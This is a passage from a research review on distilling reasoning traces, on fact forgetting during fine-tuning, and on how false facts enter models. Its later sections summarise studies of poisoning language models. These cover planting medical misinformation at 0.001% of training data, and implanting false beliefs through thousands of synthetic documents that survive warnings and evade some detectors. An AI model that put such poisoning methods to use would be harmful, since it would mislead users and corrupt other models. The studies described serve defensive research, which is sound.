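| Traces split into fixed numbers of words | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| Right answer hidden from the judge | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| GLM-4-32B as the judge | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Hunyuan-A13B as the judge | 18.2% | 26.0% |

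The student did worse every time. A gap of 17.4 points also remained among steps of similar length. Kimi-K2.6 did both the rewriting and the judging, which slightly weakens the style swap as a check.

The actual rates depend heavily on the judge. For the same base model, they range from 9.7% to 30.6% across the three judges, so the 50.3% should not be taken as the true share of false steps. GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B also often disagreed with each other about individual steps. Jiang and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

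$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Two judges who each mark 80% of steps correct would agree on 68% of steps by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 82%, kappa is (0.82 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B had a kappa of 0.434, which is only moderate agreement.

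These two judges were also uncertain about more than half of the steps. If all the uncertain steps were correct, the gap between student and base model would shrink to 1.6 points for GLM-4-32B and 0.25 for Hunyuan-A13B, but it would still be 18.1 for Kimi-K2.6. The evidence for a large effect therefore comes mainly from Kimi-K2.6, and the other two judges give weaker support for its direction.

A clinical expert then checked 150 steps for errors without knowing which model had written them. The estimated error rates were 27.4% for the base model, 40.7% for the student and 2.4% for the teacher. If the sample was split about evenly among the three, the 13-point gap between the base model and the student could easily be due to chance. Still, the three models ranked in the same order as they had with the judges, and most of the errors the expert found were substantive medical falsehoods.

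### Why the answers improved anyway

Most of the gain in accuracy came from questions on which the base model had almost chosen the right answer. Jiang and colleagues had the base model answer every question 64 times and ranked the options by how often it chose each one. The table shows the effect of training for each rank of the right option.

| Rank of the right option before training | Questions | Change in its share of votes | Majority went from wrong to right | Majority went from right to wrong |
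|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 951 | −2.2 points | 0 | 40 |
| Second | 196 | +28.0 points | 123 | 0 |
| Third | 56 | +20.2 points | 21 | 0 |
| Fourth | 22 | +27.5 points | 8 | 0 |
| No votes | 48 | +18.5 points | 7 | 0 |

Of the 159 questions that the student got right only after training, 123 already had the right option in second place in the base model's votes. A majority vote exaggerates this kind of change because only the winner counts. If the base model gives 30 votes to a wrong option and 24 to the right one, moving four votes to the right one reverses the result. The right option's average share of the votes rose by less than 5 points, from 71.4% to 76.2%, while the accuracy of the majority vote rose by almost 10. So the student probably needed little new medical knowledge and mostly became better at choosing among answers it was already giving.

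The researchers found evidence against one possible explanation for the false steps, that the student picks an answer first and then makes up reasons for it. They cut the traces off at different points and measured how probable each model's eventual answer already was. Before the first step, the probability was 0.75 for the base model and 0.64 for the student. The student also settled on its answer slightly later than the base model, though it would be expected to settle earlier if the explanation were right.

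A developer who kept only the student's traces with correct final answers, to train another model on them, would still collect many false steps. On the 784 questions that both models answered correctly in the audited trace, the step error rate was 22.1% for the base model and 37.5% for the student.

The errors may be worst where the model suggests or compares diagnoses. In those steps, the error rate rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. But a judge that knows the answer may mark a reasonable alternative diagnosis as false. When the answer was hidden from the judge, the rate rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, which could be due to chance.

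### Where the pattern weakens

The researchers also trained four other students and tested each on 500 questions, with one answer per question.

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Step error rate before | Step error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 76.6% | 31.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
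| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

The damage was smaller in the two larger Qwen models, and Mistral-7B's steps seem to have improved. Jiang and colleagues think Mistral was so weak at the start that it learned basic skills from the traces. But the judge was uncertain about 14.9% of the trained Mistral's steps. If all of those were false, its error rate would be about 57%, the same as before training. Mistral clearly doesn't fit the pattern, but its results are only weak evidence that training can make a model's steps more accurate.

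When a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, wrote the traces, Qwen3-8B's step error rate rose less, to 41.1% rather than 50.3%, but so did its majority-vote accuracy, to 78.8% rather than 84.4%.

On ARC-Challenge (school science questions), a separately trained Qwen3-8B improved from 92.6% to 94.6%, and its step error rate hardly changed, from 9.2% to 8.6%. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems), accuracy stayed at about 92.5% while the step error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. The researchers treat the mathematics result as a separate case because the teacher's steps there had more errors than the base model's. The result still suggests that the damage isn't limited to medicine.

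The proposed explanation is that a short answer does little to limit what a long rationale can say. A medical trace may describe symptoms, mechanisms and reasons to rule out other diseases, but the answer is a single letter, and many explanations, true and false, can lead to it. In the invented trial, the made-up story about a receptor leads to the right answer just as well as the real finding. In school science, the reasoning is short and closely tied to the answer, so a false step is more likely to produce a wrong answer.

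Imitation could then cause the damage because the student learns how the teacher writes an explanation better than it learns the medicine. During training, it copies the teacher's claims about particular patients. A new question needs different claims, and the student may fill in the explanation with false ones. This would also explain why the damage is smaller in larger students, which have usually learned more medicine and can fill in true claims.

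The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it, because ARC-Challenge differs from MedQA in other ways too. For example, it is much easier, and the base model already got more than 90% of the questions right. A better test would use the same medical questions and vary only how much of the reasoning the answer has to contain.

### Traces with wrong answers still teach

Models learn false steps easily, but training on faulty traces mostly doesn't ruin their answers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces, then on versions they had damaged in different ways, and on a similar number of traces with wrong answers. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests.

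| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct, with 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| Correct, with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Correct, with all digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Correct, with all steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Correct, with all steps deleted and only the written solution left | 49.5% |
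| Correct, with all steps replaced by steps from other traces | 44.5% |

The order of the steps and the links between them mattered much more than whether the numbers were right. In the last three rows, the final written solution was still correct, but the student gained nothing or got worse. After training on shuffled steps, the student began more than 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

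Li and colleagues conclude that the content of individual steps has little effect. This slightly overstates their results, since traces with wrong answers produced only two-thirds of the gain from correct ones. But most of the 3.2-point difference comes from one test of 30 competition problems, on which the student trained on wrong answers solved three fewer. The experiment is too small to show whether wrong answers do a little harm or none.

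In a larger replication, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between training on traces with right answers and training on traces with wrong ones. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems, of which 22,222 had right answers and 25,778 had wrong ones. They then trained separate copies of four models on each set. On average, the wrong traces produced 94.7% of the gain in mathematics scores that the right ones did. Qwen3-4B-Base went from 19.1% to 42.8% with the right traces and to 43.2% with the wrong ones. With standard fine-tuning, the largest difference was in Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 17.5% to 29.2% with the right traces and to 26.7% with the wrong ones.

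The result was similar on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 16.0% to 34.8% after training on right traces and to 36.4% after training on wrong ones. Guessing would score about 25%, so the base model was probably often failing to give a usable answer. Part of the gain may therefore have come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form, which a wrong trace can teach as well as a right one.

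Two further tests suggest that the students weren't mainly learning facts from the traces. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained only on traces that ended in wrong answers, yet it then solved 34.6% of the same problems, 21.5 points more than before. Qwen3-8B-Base improved about as much from training on 444 problems it could already solve as from training on 3,000 random ones. This fits the medical result, where most of the gain came from answers the base model was already giving.

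But the wrong traces were often nearly right. In Yu and colleagues' example, the model has to multiply a long series of fractions. It recognises the pattern and cancels the terms correctly, but starts counting from 2 instead of 1, so the final answer is wrong. A student can learn the method from such a trace. The researchers say that their conclusion applies to slips of this kind and may not extend to reasoning that fails completely.

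Two other papers also suggest that traces with wrong answers can be useful for training. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on one set of competition problems and 53.3% on another, compared with 43.3% and 33.3% after training on only the 421 traces with right answers. The unfiltered set was more than twice as large, which may explain some of the difference. Filtering had also removed many of the long traces on hard problems. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on model-written traces with wrong answers can even work better than training on correct solutions written by people. It suggests this is partly because model-written text is closer to what the student would write.

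### OpenThoughts and the case against filtering

Developers have acted on results like these. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) describe more than 1,000 experiments behind OpenThoughts 3, the set of 1.2 million reasoning examples mentioned in the first section. To test filters for mathematics, they had a teacher model write 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the answers that passed. The trained model averaged 64.8% on mathematics tests when the answers were selected at random, but only 61.4% when a GPT model had verified them. Training on all 63,200 answers gave 65.6%.

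For science questions, the best filter kept only the longest answers. No filter in any subject clearly beat keeping every answer, so Guha and colleagues used them all. Their final model, trained on the full set without rewards, scored 53.7% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 24.6% for the model they started from.

A model with better test scores isn't always a better teacher. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on another science test, but student models learned more from QwQ-32B in every subject. A developer therefore can't choose a teacher by its test scores alone, and may choose one that makes more mistakes because its students score higher.

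Students may not need complete traces either. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, cut a block from the middle of each trace, removing about 20% of the text overall. Across three models, the average score on two mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond rose by 1.1 to 1.7 points. Gains this small may be partly luck, but the cut did no harm. Li and colleagues found that deleting steps caused damage, but they deleted steps from throughout the trace, whereas the middle of a long trace often consists of repeated checks and abandoned attempts.

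### Final answers and true steps

None of these experiments on wrong, unfiltered or shortened traces measured how many false statements the students went on to make. The researchers say a wrong trace "works" if it raises the number of right final answers. The medical audit did measure false statements, but it didn't compare students trained on true steps with students trained on false ones, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the teacher's errors. The obvious next experiment is to train one student on traces with true steps and another on the same traces with some steps made false, then score the answers and steps of both students.

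In mathematics, at least, a model can make more mistakes while reasoning and still reach the right answer more often. *ReJump* (2025) compared models before and after training on a teacher's traces, using mathematics problems and a number puzzle. After training, a smaller share of the solutions the models tried succeeded, but they tried more solutions, and more varied ones, so their final answers were right more often. This works when a model can detect that an attempt has failed. It can check a sum by redoing it, but it can't establish whether a drug acts on a certain receptor by reasoning for longer.

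The kind of error probably matters too. Random digits and scattered slips contain no pattern for a student to learn, unlike the consistent errors in Krestnikov's experiments. A teacher that writes from scientific papers can also make consistent errors, such as over-broad claims, and these may harm a student more than slips in arithmetic do.

If only the student model's final answers matter, the evidence favours training on more traces over paying to filter them. If people will read its reasoning, or another model will be trained on it, the developer needs to check a sample of the student's reasoning steps after training, because the steps can get worse even when accuracy and calibration both improve.

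### Adding rewards to the training

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested whether this second stage affects factual accuracy. They gave reasoning models closed-book questions from SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA, and compared each model with a version that doesn't reason.

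| Model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Distillation only | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation only | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation only | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation only | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |
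| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning and rewards | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning and rewards | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | Fine-tuning and rewards | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning and rewards | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |

Averaged over the two sets, all five distilled models got worse, while all four models trained with both fine-tuning and rewards got better. Three models trained with rewards but no fine-tuning lost between 5.6 and 29.9 points on TriviaQA.

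The contrast is less clear than it looks, because Yao and colleagues used models released by other developers and couldn't always get the right version for comparison. They compared the distilled models with the base models they were trained from. But they compared Qwen3-32B with itself with its reasoning mode off, which measures the effect of reasoning before answering rather than the effect of training. For DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4-Z1-9B, they had to use chat models. Outside the distilled group, only GLM-4-Z1-32B was compared with its base model, and it gained just 0.6 and 2.7 points.

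Calibration error on TriviaQA was higher than in the base model by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B and by 0.015 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but 0.026 lower for GLM-4-Z1-32B. In the medical audit, distillation had improved calibration, probably because the student model was trained and tested on the same kind of question. Developers train most reasoning models on mathematics and code, from which a model can't learn how reliable its memory for trivia is.

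*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites growing evidence that reasoning models invent more facts, but reports debate over whether this also applies to models trained with both fine-tuning and rewards. In medicine, *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning followed by training with rewards led to higher scores than either method alone, though the scores measured the accuracy of the answers.

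*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) comes closer to the medical audit because it scored the reasoning steps. Fine-tuning led medical models to use more specialist knowledge but lowered a measure of how much each step contributes, from 0.39 to 0.22. Rewards raised the factual correctness of the steps by 12.4 points in a model that had not been fine-tuned, but by only 2.2 points in one that had. The smaller gain fits Jiang and colleagues' claim about short answers. A reward for choosing the right letter constrains a long medical explanation no better than the letter itself does, so a developer who wants true steps probably has to score them.

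## What fine-tuning does to the facts a model holds

The student models in the last section mostly got better at using what they already knew. But text made from new papers also contains facts that the base model lacks, and some of its sentences are false. Learning new facts, even true ones, can make a model forget others. False facts can also replace true ones, and a plausible falsehood is hard to correct once a model has learned it.

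### Sorting facts into known and unknown

To study the first danger, researchers have to find out what a model knows before they train it. The usual method comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They took closed-book questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question in ten prompts that began with different random sets of four similar questions and their answers. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness.

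| Category | How the model did | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Right only in some of the sampled answers | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

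They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When they stopped training at the point where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on the test. A simple equation accounts for most of the variation in test accuracy:

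$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

N is the size of the training set, and the other two numbers count the known and unknown examples in it that the model has learned so far. Suppose half the set is unknown. A model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown examples too, its predicted score falls to 36.4%, which cancels the whole benefit of the training.

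Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping early or removing the unknown facts. Both work, but only by keeping the model from learning anything new, so they don't help a developer who wants it to learn what recent papers found. Keeping only the best-known facts isn't ideal either, since a model trained on those alone scored 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for one trained on facts classed as "maybe known".

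### New facts push out old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a cleaner design in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They used only the two extreme categories, training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. They left other highly known facts out of training, so any fall in accuracy on those means that the model has forgotten something.

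In the first pass or two, the model learned the format of the task, and accuracy on the held-out known facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts, and it stopped falling once the model had learned nearly all of them. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out of training, there was no such fall and accuracy ended at 95.8%, so the loss in this experiment came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

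Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ended at 85–86% accuracy with the new facts and 95–97% without them. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model held less securely. In the small model, it fell from about 64% to 43% on "maybe known" facts. Much of a model's knowledge of specialist science is probably of this kind, so a test that covers only well-known facts would understate the loss.

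Training only on highly known facts also lowered accuracy on weakly known facts, from about 16% to 5%, whereas training on the mixture lowered it only to about 14%. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that the best-known facts alone make a poor training set.

### Three explanations for the forgetting

There are three possible explanations for why a model may get more facts wrong after fine-tuning. The first is that fine-tuning shows the model an answer to every question, including those it could not have answered, so it may learn to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The second is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones. The third is interference, in which a new fact disturbs facts whose subjects the model represents similarly.

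Kaplan and colleagues compared these explanations by teaching the model which countries certain invented places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The behavioural explanation predicts that both kinds do similar damage, since both teach the model to answer questions about things it had never learned. The capacity explanation predicts the same, because a fact takes up room whatever its subject is called.

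The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million new facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on held-out known facts by 39 points. When the places had random identifiers instead, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points, however many facts the model learned. Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of an identifier. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the original model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities, where 1 means two representations point in the same direction.

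| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory shows why similarity would matter. Suppose the network stores each fact as a link between a vector for its subject, k, and a vector for its answer, u. One small training step on a new fact with answer a then changes the score of any answer y to an old question by

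$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

Here η is the size of the step, ū is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. If enough of these changes add up, "Greece" overtakes "Italy". A random identifier barely overlaps with Milan, so the last factor is close to zero and learning a fact about the identifier barely changes the scores for Milan.

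This is good evidence for interference, though it comes from one kind of fact and a small model. It doesn't entirely rule out the behavioural explanation. The model could answer all the held-out questions before training, so they can't show whether it has also become more likely to guess at questions it can't answer.

If interference is the main cause, papers are awkward training material because scientists tend to give new things names that resemble old ones. Dulaglutide, the diabetes drug from an earlier section, shares the ending "-glutide" with semaglutide and liraglutide. A student trained on a hundred results about a new drug in this family might get worse at recalling facts about the others. This is a guess based on the city experiment, and a developer could check it by testing the student on the older drugs before and after training.

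### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

The more useful of Kaplan and colleagues' two remedies is self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. This is distillation in the older sense, which matches probabilities rather than written text. They first trained the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on the known and unknown facts together with this loss:

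$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_{KL}\!\left(p_j^{\text{saved}} \,\|\, p_j\right)$$

L_task is the ordinary imitation loss. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities p have moved from the saved copy's, summed over the n tokens of an example. The temperature τ, set to 0.5, sharpens both sets of probabilities before the comparison, and λ is the weight of the penalty. At λ = 1 the model still learned the new facts. Larger values of λ protected the old facts better but slowed learning.

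The second remedy is selective freezing, in which the developer trains some parts of the network and leaves the rest unchanged. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store many of the model's facts. The table compares these remedies with ordinary fine-tuning and with LoRA, a popular method that uses less computing power because it trains only a small set of added parameters.

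| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA (best setting) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. It requires extra computation because the saved copy also has to process every training example. LoRA helped much less, as did three methods that limit how far the parameters move, which ended between 80% and 83%. Kaplan and colleagues argue that such methods restrain all changes alike, whereas self-distillation restrains the changes in the output that cause the interference.

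Training only the attention layers protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. That suits a developer who wants to teach a format, such as the layout of a summary, without adding knowledge. It might also keep out some of the teacher's false statements, though nobody has tested this. Kaplan and colleagues are inconsistent about how reliable the method is. The table's figures are for the small model, but in discussing the larger ones they write that limiting training to the attention parameters was not enough, and that they had to train just one of the four groups within the attention layers.

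They also tried both remedies when training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the early instruction set mentioned in the first section. A judge model then compared the trained model's answers with reference answers.

| | Answers preferred to the reference | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
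| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Kaplan and colleagues emphasise that ordinary fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any of the runs. But it ended only 2.6 points below the model's accuracy before training, a loss of about six of the 229 test questions. The remedies did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the problem looks much smaller on ordinary instruction data than in the controlled experiment. A likely reason is that most of the facts in Alpaca were not new to the model. Text made from this year's papers would contain more new facts.

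### Adding known facts at the end

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a simpler remedy that depends on the order of the training data. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B on the facts for 2,000 of these people and left out the other 1,000. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about people from the first group, but for one of the four types of fact, they used only questions about people from the second group.

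The model lost much of its existing knowledge of that type. When the birth-year examples were all new, accuracy on the birth years of known people was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% when every example was about a known person. Accuracy on the other types barely fell, presumably because training still included known examples of them. On real-world questions with no such examples in training, accuracy fell a little more, from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%, depending on which type was new.

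A few new facts did more damage when they were the only examples of their type than when the training set also included facts of that type that the model already knew. This matters for text made from papers because a paper may introduce a type of fact that appears nowhere else in the training set, such as scores on a new test. A developer could pair questions about such facts with similar questions that the base model already answers correctly.

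Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, trains the model on the new facts first and on a small set of known facts last. They tested it with training sets in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the facts were known and the rest were new. At 20%, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even 5% at the end worked much better than the same examples shuffled in throughout. The method also helped with types of fact that the final examples did not cover, so the benefit did not come only from repeating particular answers. It takes almost no extra work, but a developer who uses it should check afterwards that the model still retains the new facts.

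Dang and colleagues trace the forgetting to attention. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name when answering and more to the rest of the question. The damage then spread to questions with similar wording. Performance fell by 17–19% on reworded questions that shared most of their tokens with the training question, even if the meaning had changed, and by 6–7% on those that shared only about 50–60%.

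Shared wording can't be the only cause, because when Kaplan and colleagues trained on random identifiers instead of realistic names and kept everything else the same, the training did little harm. Similar names and similar wording may both matter. Question-answer pairs made from papers often have both, since pipelines such as the one for CS-54K generate questions on a fixed list of topics.

Continued pretraining doesn't avoid the problem. Dang and colleagues also used it to teach the model new birth years, with the questions and answers joined into running text. Accuracy on birth years the model already knew was then 56.0%, compared with 65.5% after the same training on known people. With ten times as much data, the figures were 13.0% and 81.7%. They attribute the difference to the number of training updates, which matters because training on a real corpus involves far more updates than a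 laboratory experiment.

### How many false documents it takes

None of these remedies separates true facts from false ones. With self-distillation, a student would still learn a teacher's false statement, but with less damage to its other knowledge.

Even a very small amount of false text can affect a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by planting medical misinformation in a popular training set. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% when the misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem. To detect harmful answers, the team checked the model's output against a database of known medical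 relationships. This caught 91.9% of them, but about one in five flagged answers was harmless.

Even 0.001% of a training set of 100 billion tokens is a million tokens, or about 2,000 short articles. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of similar amounts of false text. The study used a model to write documents, such as news stories, textbook passages and academic papers, that all presented one false claim as true. It then trained Llama 3.3 70B on the documents with a pretraining loss, one false claim at a time. The model usually began to treat the claim as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

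The model had some reason to reject these claims, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, or that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. An obscure claim that contradicts nothing the model knows probably needs much less training. Dang and colleagues showed their small model each invented biography in only 5 to 50 different wordings, and after fine-tuning it correctly answered about half of the questions about these people.

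A single wrong question-answer pair is therefore unlikely to change much of what a model holds about a well-documented subject. Repetition is the greater risk, and pipelines repeat a paper's claims by design when they turn it into summaries, question-answer pairs and reasoning traces. Slocum and colleagues found that, with the total held at 40,000 documents, more varied documents hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions but made the model much more likely to apply the false claim in related tasks. Consistency and clear restatement of the claim also mattered a lot, while the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made almost no difference. So a false result from an obscure source may do as much damage as one from a famous hospital if the teacher model repeats it as often.

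### How firmly a model holds a false fact

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims after training on 40,000 documents for each. The model used them well beyond direct questions. For example, the one trained on the false baking temperature also applied it when writing software for an oven. They then put the models under pressure in several ways:

- They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. This lowered its agreement with the false claim only slightly.
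- They had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns and point out contradictions. The trained models mostly held their position, whereas models that had only been given the claim in a prompt often gave it up.
- They had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. This made almost no difference, and the model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

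Models held planted claims less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the false law in physics problems, but could point out the error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The most plausible claims were the hardest to detect. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate planted falsehoods from true statements using a smaller model's internal activity. The classifiers worked on most of the claims, but failed on all those about events after the model's training data ended and on three of five about slightly earlier events.

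Larger models learned the false claims as readily as smaller ones, or more so. Better models may therefore still learn a teacher's errors, at least when the errors are plausible. In the invented trial, the false claim "the drug lowers the symptom score in patients over 65" is plausible because nothing in general medical knowledge rules it out.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found similar firmness in a newer set of 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact. When asked whether various things were real or fictional, these models were also worse than the original Qwen3-8B at telling the difference, although their scores on three standard benchmarks stayed about the same. A student model with this fault might be more willing to accept a reference or a method that doesn't exist.

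### Warnings in the text

Labelling doubtful material as false may not stop a model from learning it. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. Both versions reduced the model's acceptance of the most absurd claims, but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. Yet when the model was shown such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, it easily identified the document as untrustworthy.

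The only label that stopped the model from learning the plausible claims was an instruction at the start of material written as conversations. It told the model that the claims were false and that it must pretend they were true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. The same instruction was less effective in front of ordinary documents.

This is partly because training with the imitation loss raises the probability of every token in the false sentence, even if a warning at the top of the document changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The experiments did not include retraction notices, but the results suggest that developers should remove retracted papers from the collection rather than mark them as retracted.

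### Leaving the facts in a searchable store

Developers can avoid much of this by keeping new facts outside the model. *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations* (Turner, 2026) describes one such system, which Asai and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. OpenScholar searches 236 million passages from 45 million open-access papers and writes its answer from what it finds. It then criticises its draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises.

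Asai and colleagues tested the system on nearly 3,000 questions from experts. A version with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o, a much larger model, by 6.1% on correctness. GPT-4o invented 78–90% of its citations when it had to cite recent papers from memory. In a separate comparison, 16 experts preferred the small version's answers to human-written ones 51% of the time, and this rose to 70% when the system used GPT-4o as its model. Turner points out that GPT-4o is long out of date and that newer models invent far fewer citations, so the size of the advantage today is unclear.

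A store of papers has advantages that don't depend on those scores. If a journal retracts a paper, the developer can delete it from the store, and the next answer will not use it. Removing a false fact from a trained model is much harder. Adding a paper to the store also can't erase what the model learned from another one. Readers can open the passage a claim came from.

Retrieval may miss the one sentence that limits a finding, as it did with the older patients in the invented trial, and it returns false papers as readily as true ones. It also doesn't prevent over-broad claims. The research systems that Singha Roy and colleagues tested could all search for sources, but they still often overstated the evidence.

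The two approaches can be combined. A developer can fine-tune a model on facts it already holds, to train it to read papers and write careful answers, and leave the new findings in the store. This fits the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning is best at helping a model use its existing knowledge.

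## How much synthetic text to use, and what repeated rounds do

Developers usually need synthetic text to teach a model the findings of scientific papers, because a model seldom learns a fact from a single statement of it. Rewording a source many times works better than repeating it, and mixing the reworded text with human text usually works better than using it alone. When each model trains on the previous model's output over repeated rounds, rare content increasingly disappears. Keeping the original papers in the training data prevents most of that loss.

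### Rewording a text instead of repeating it

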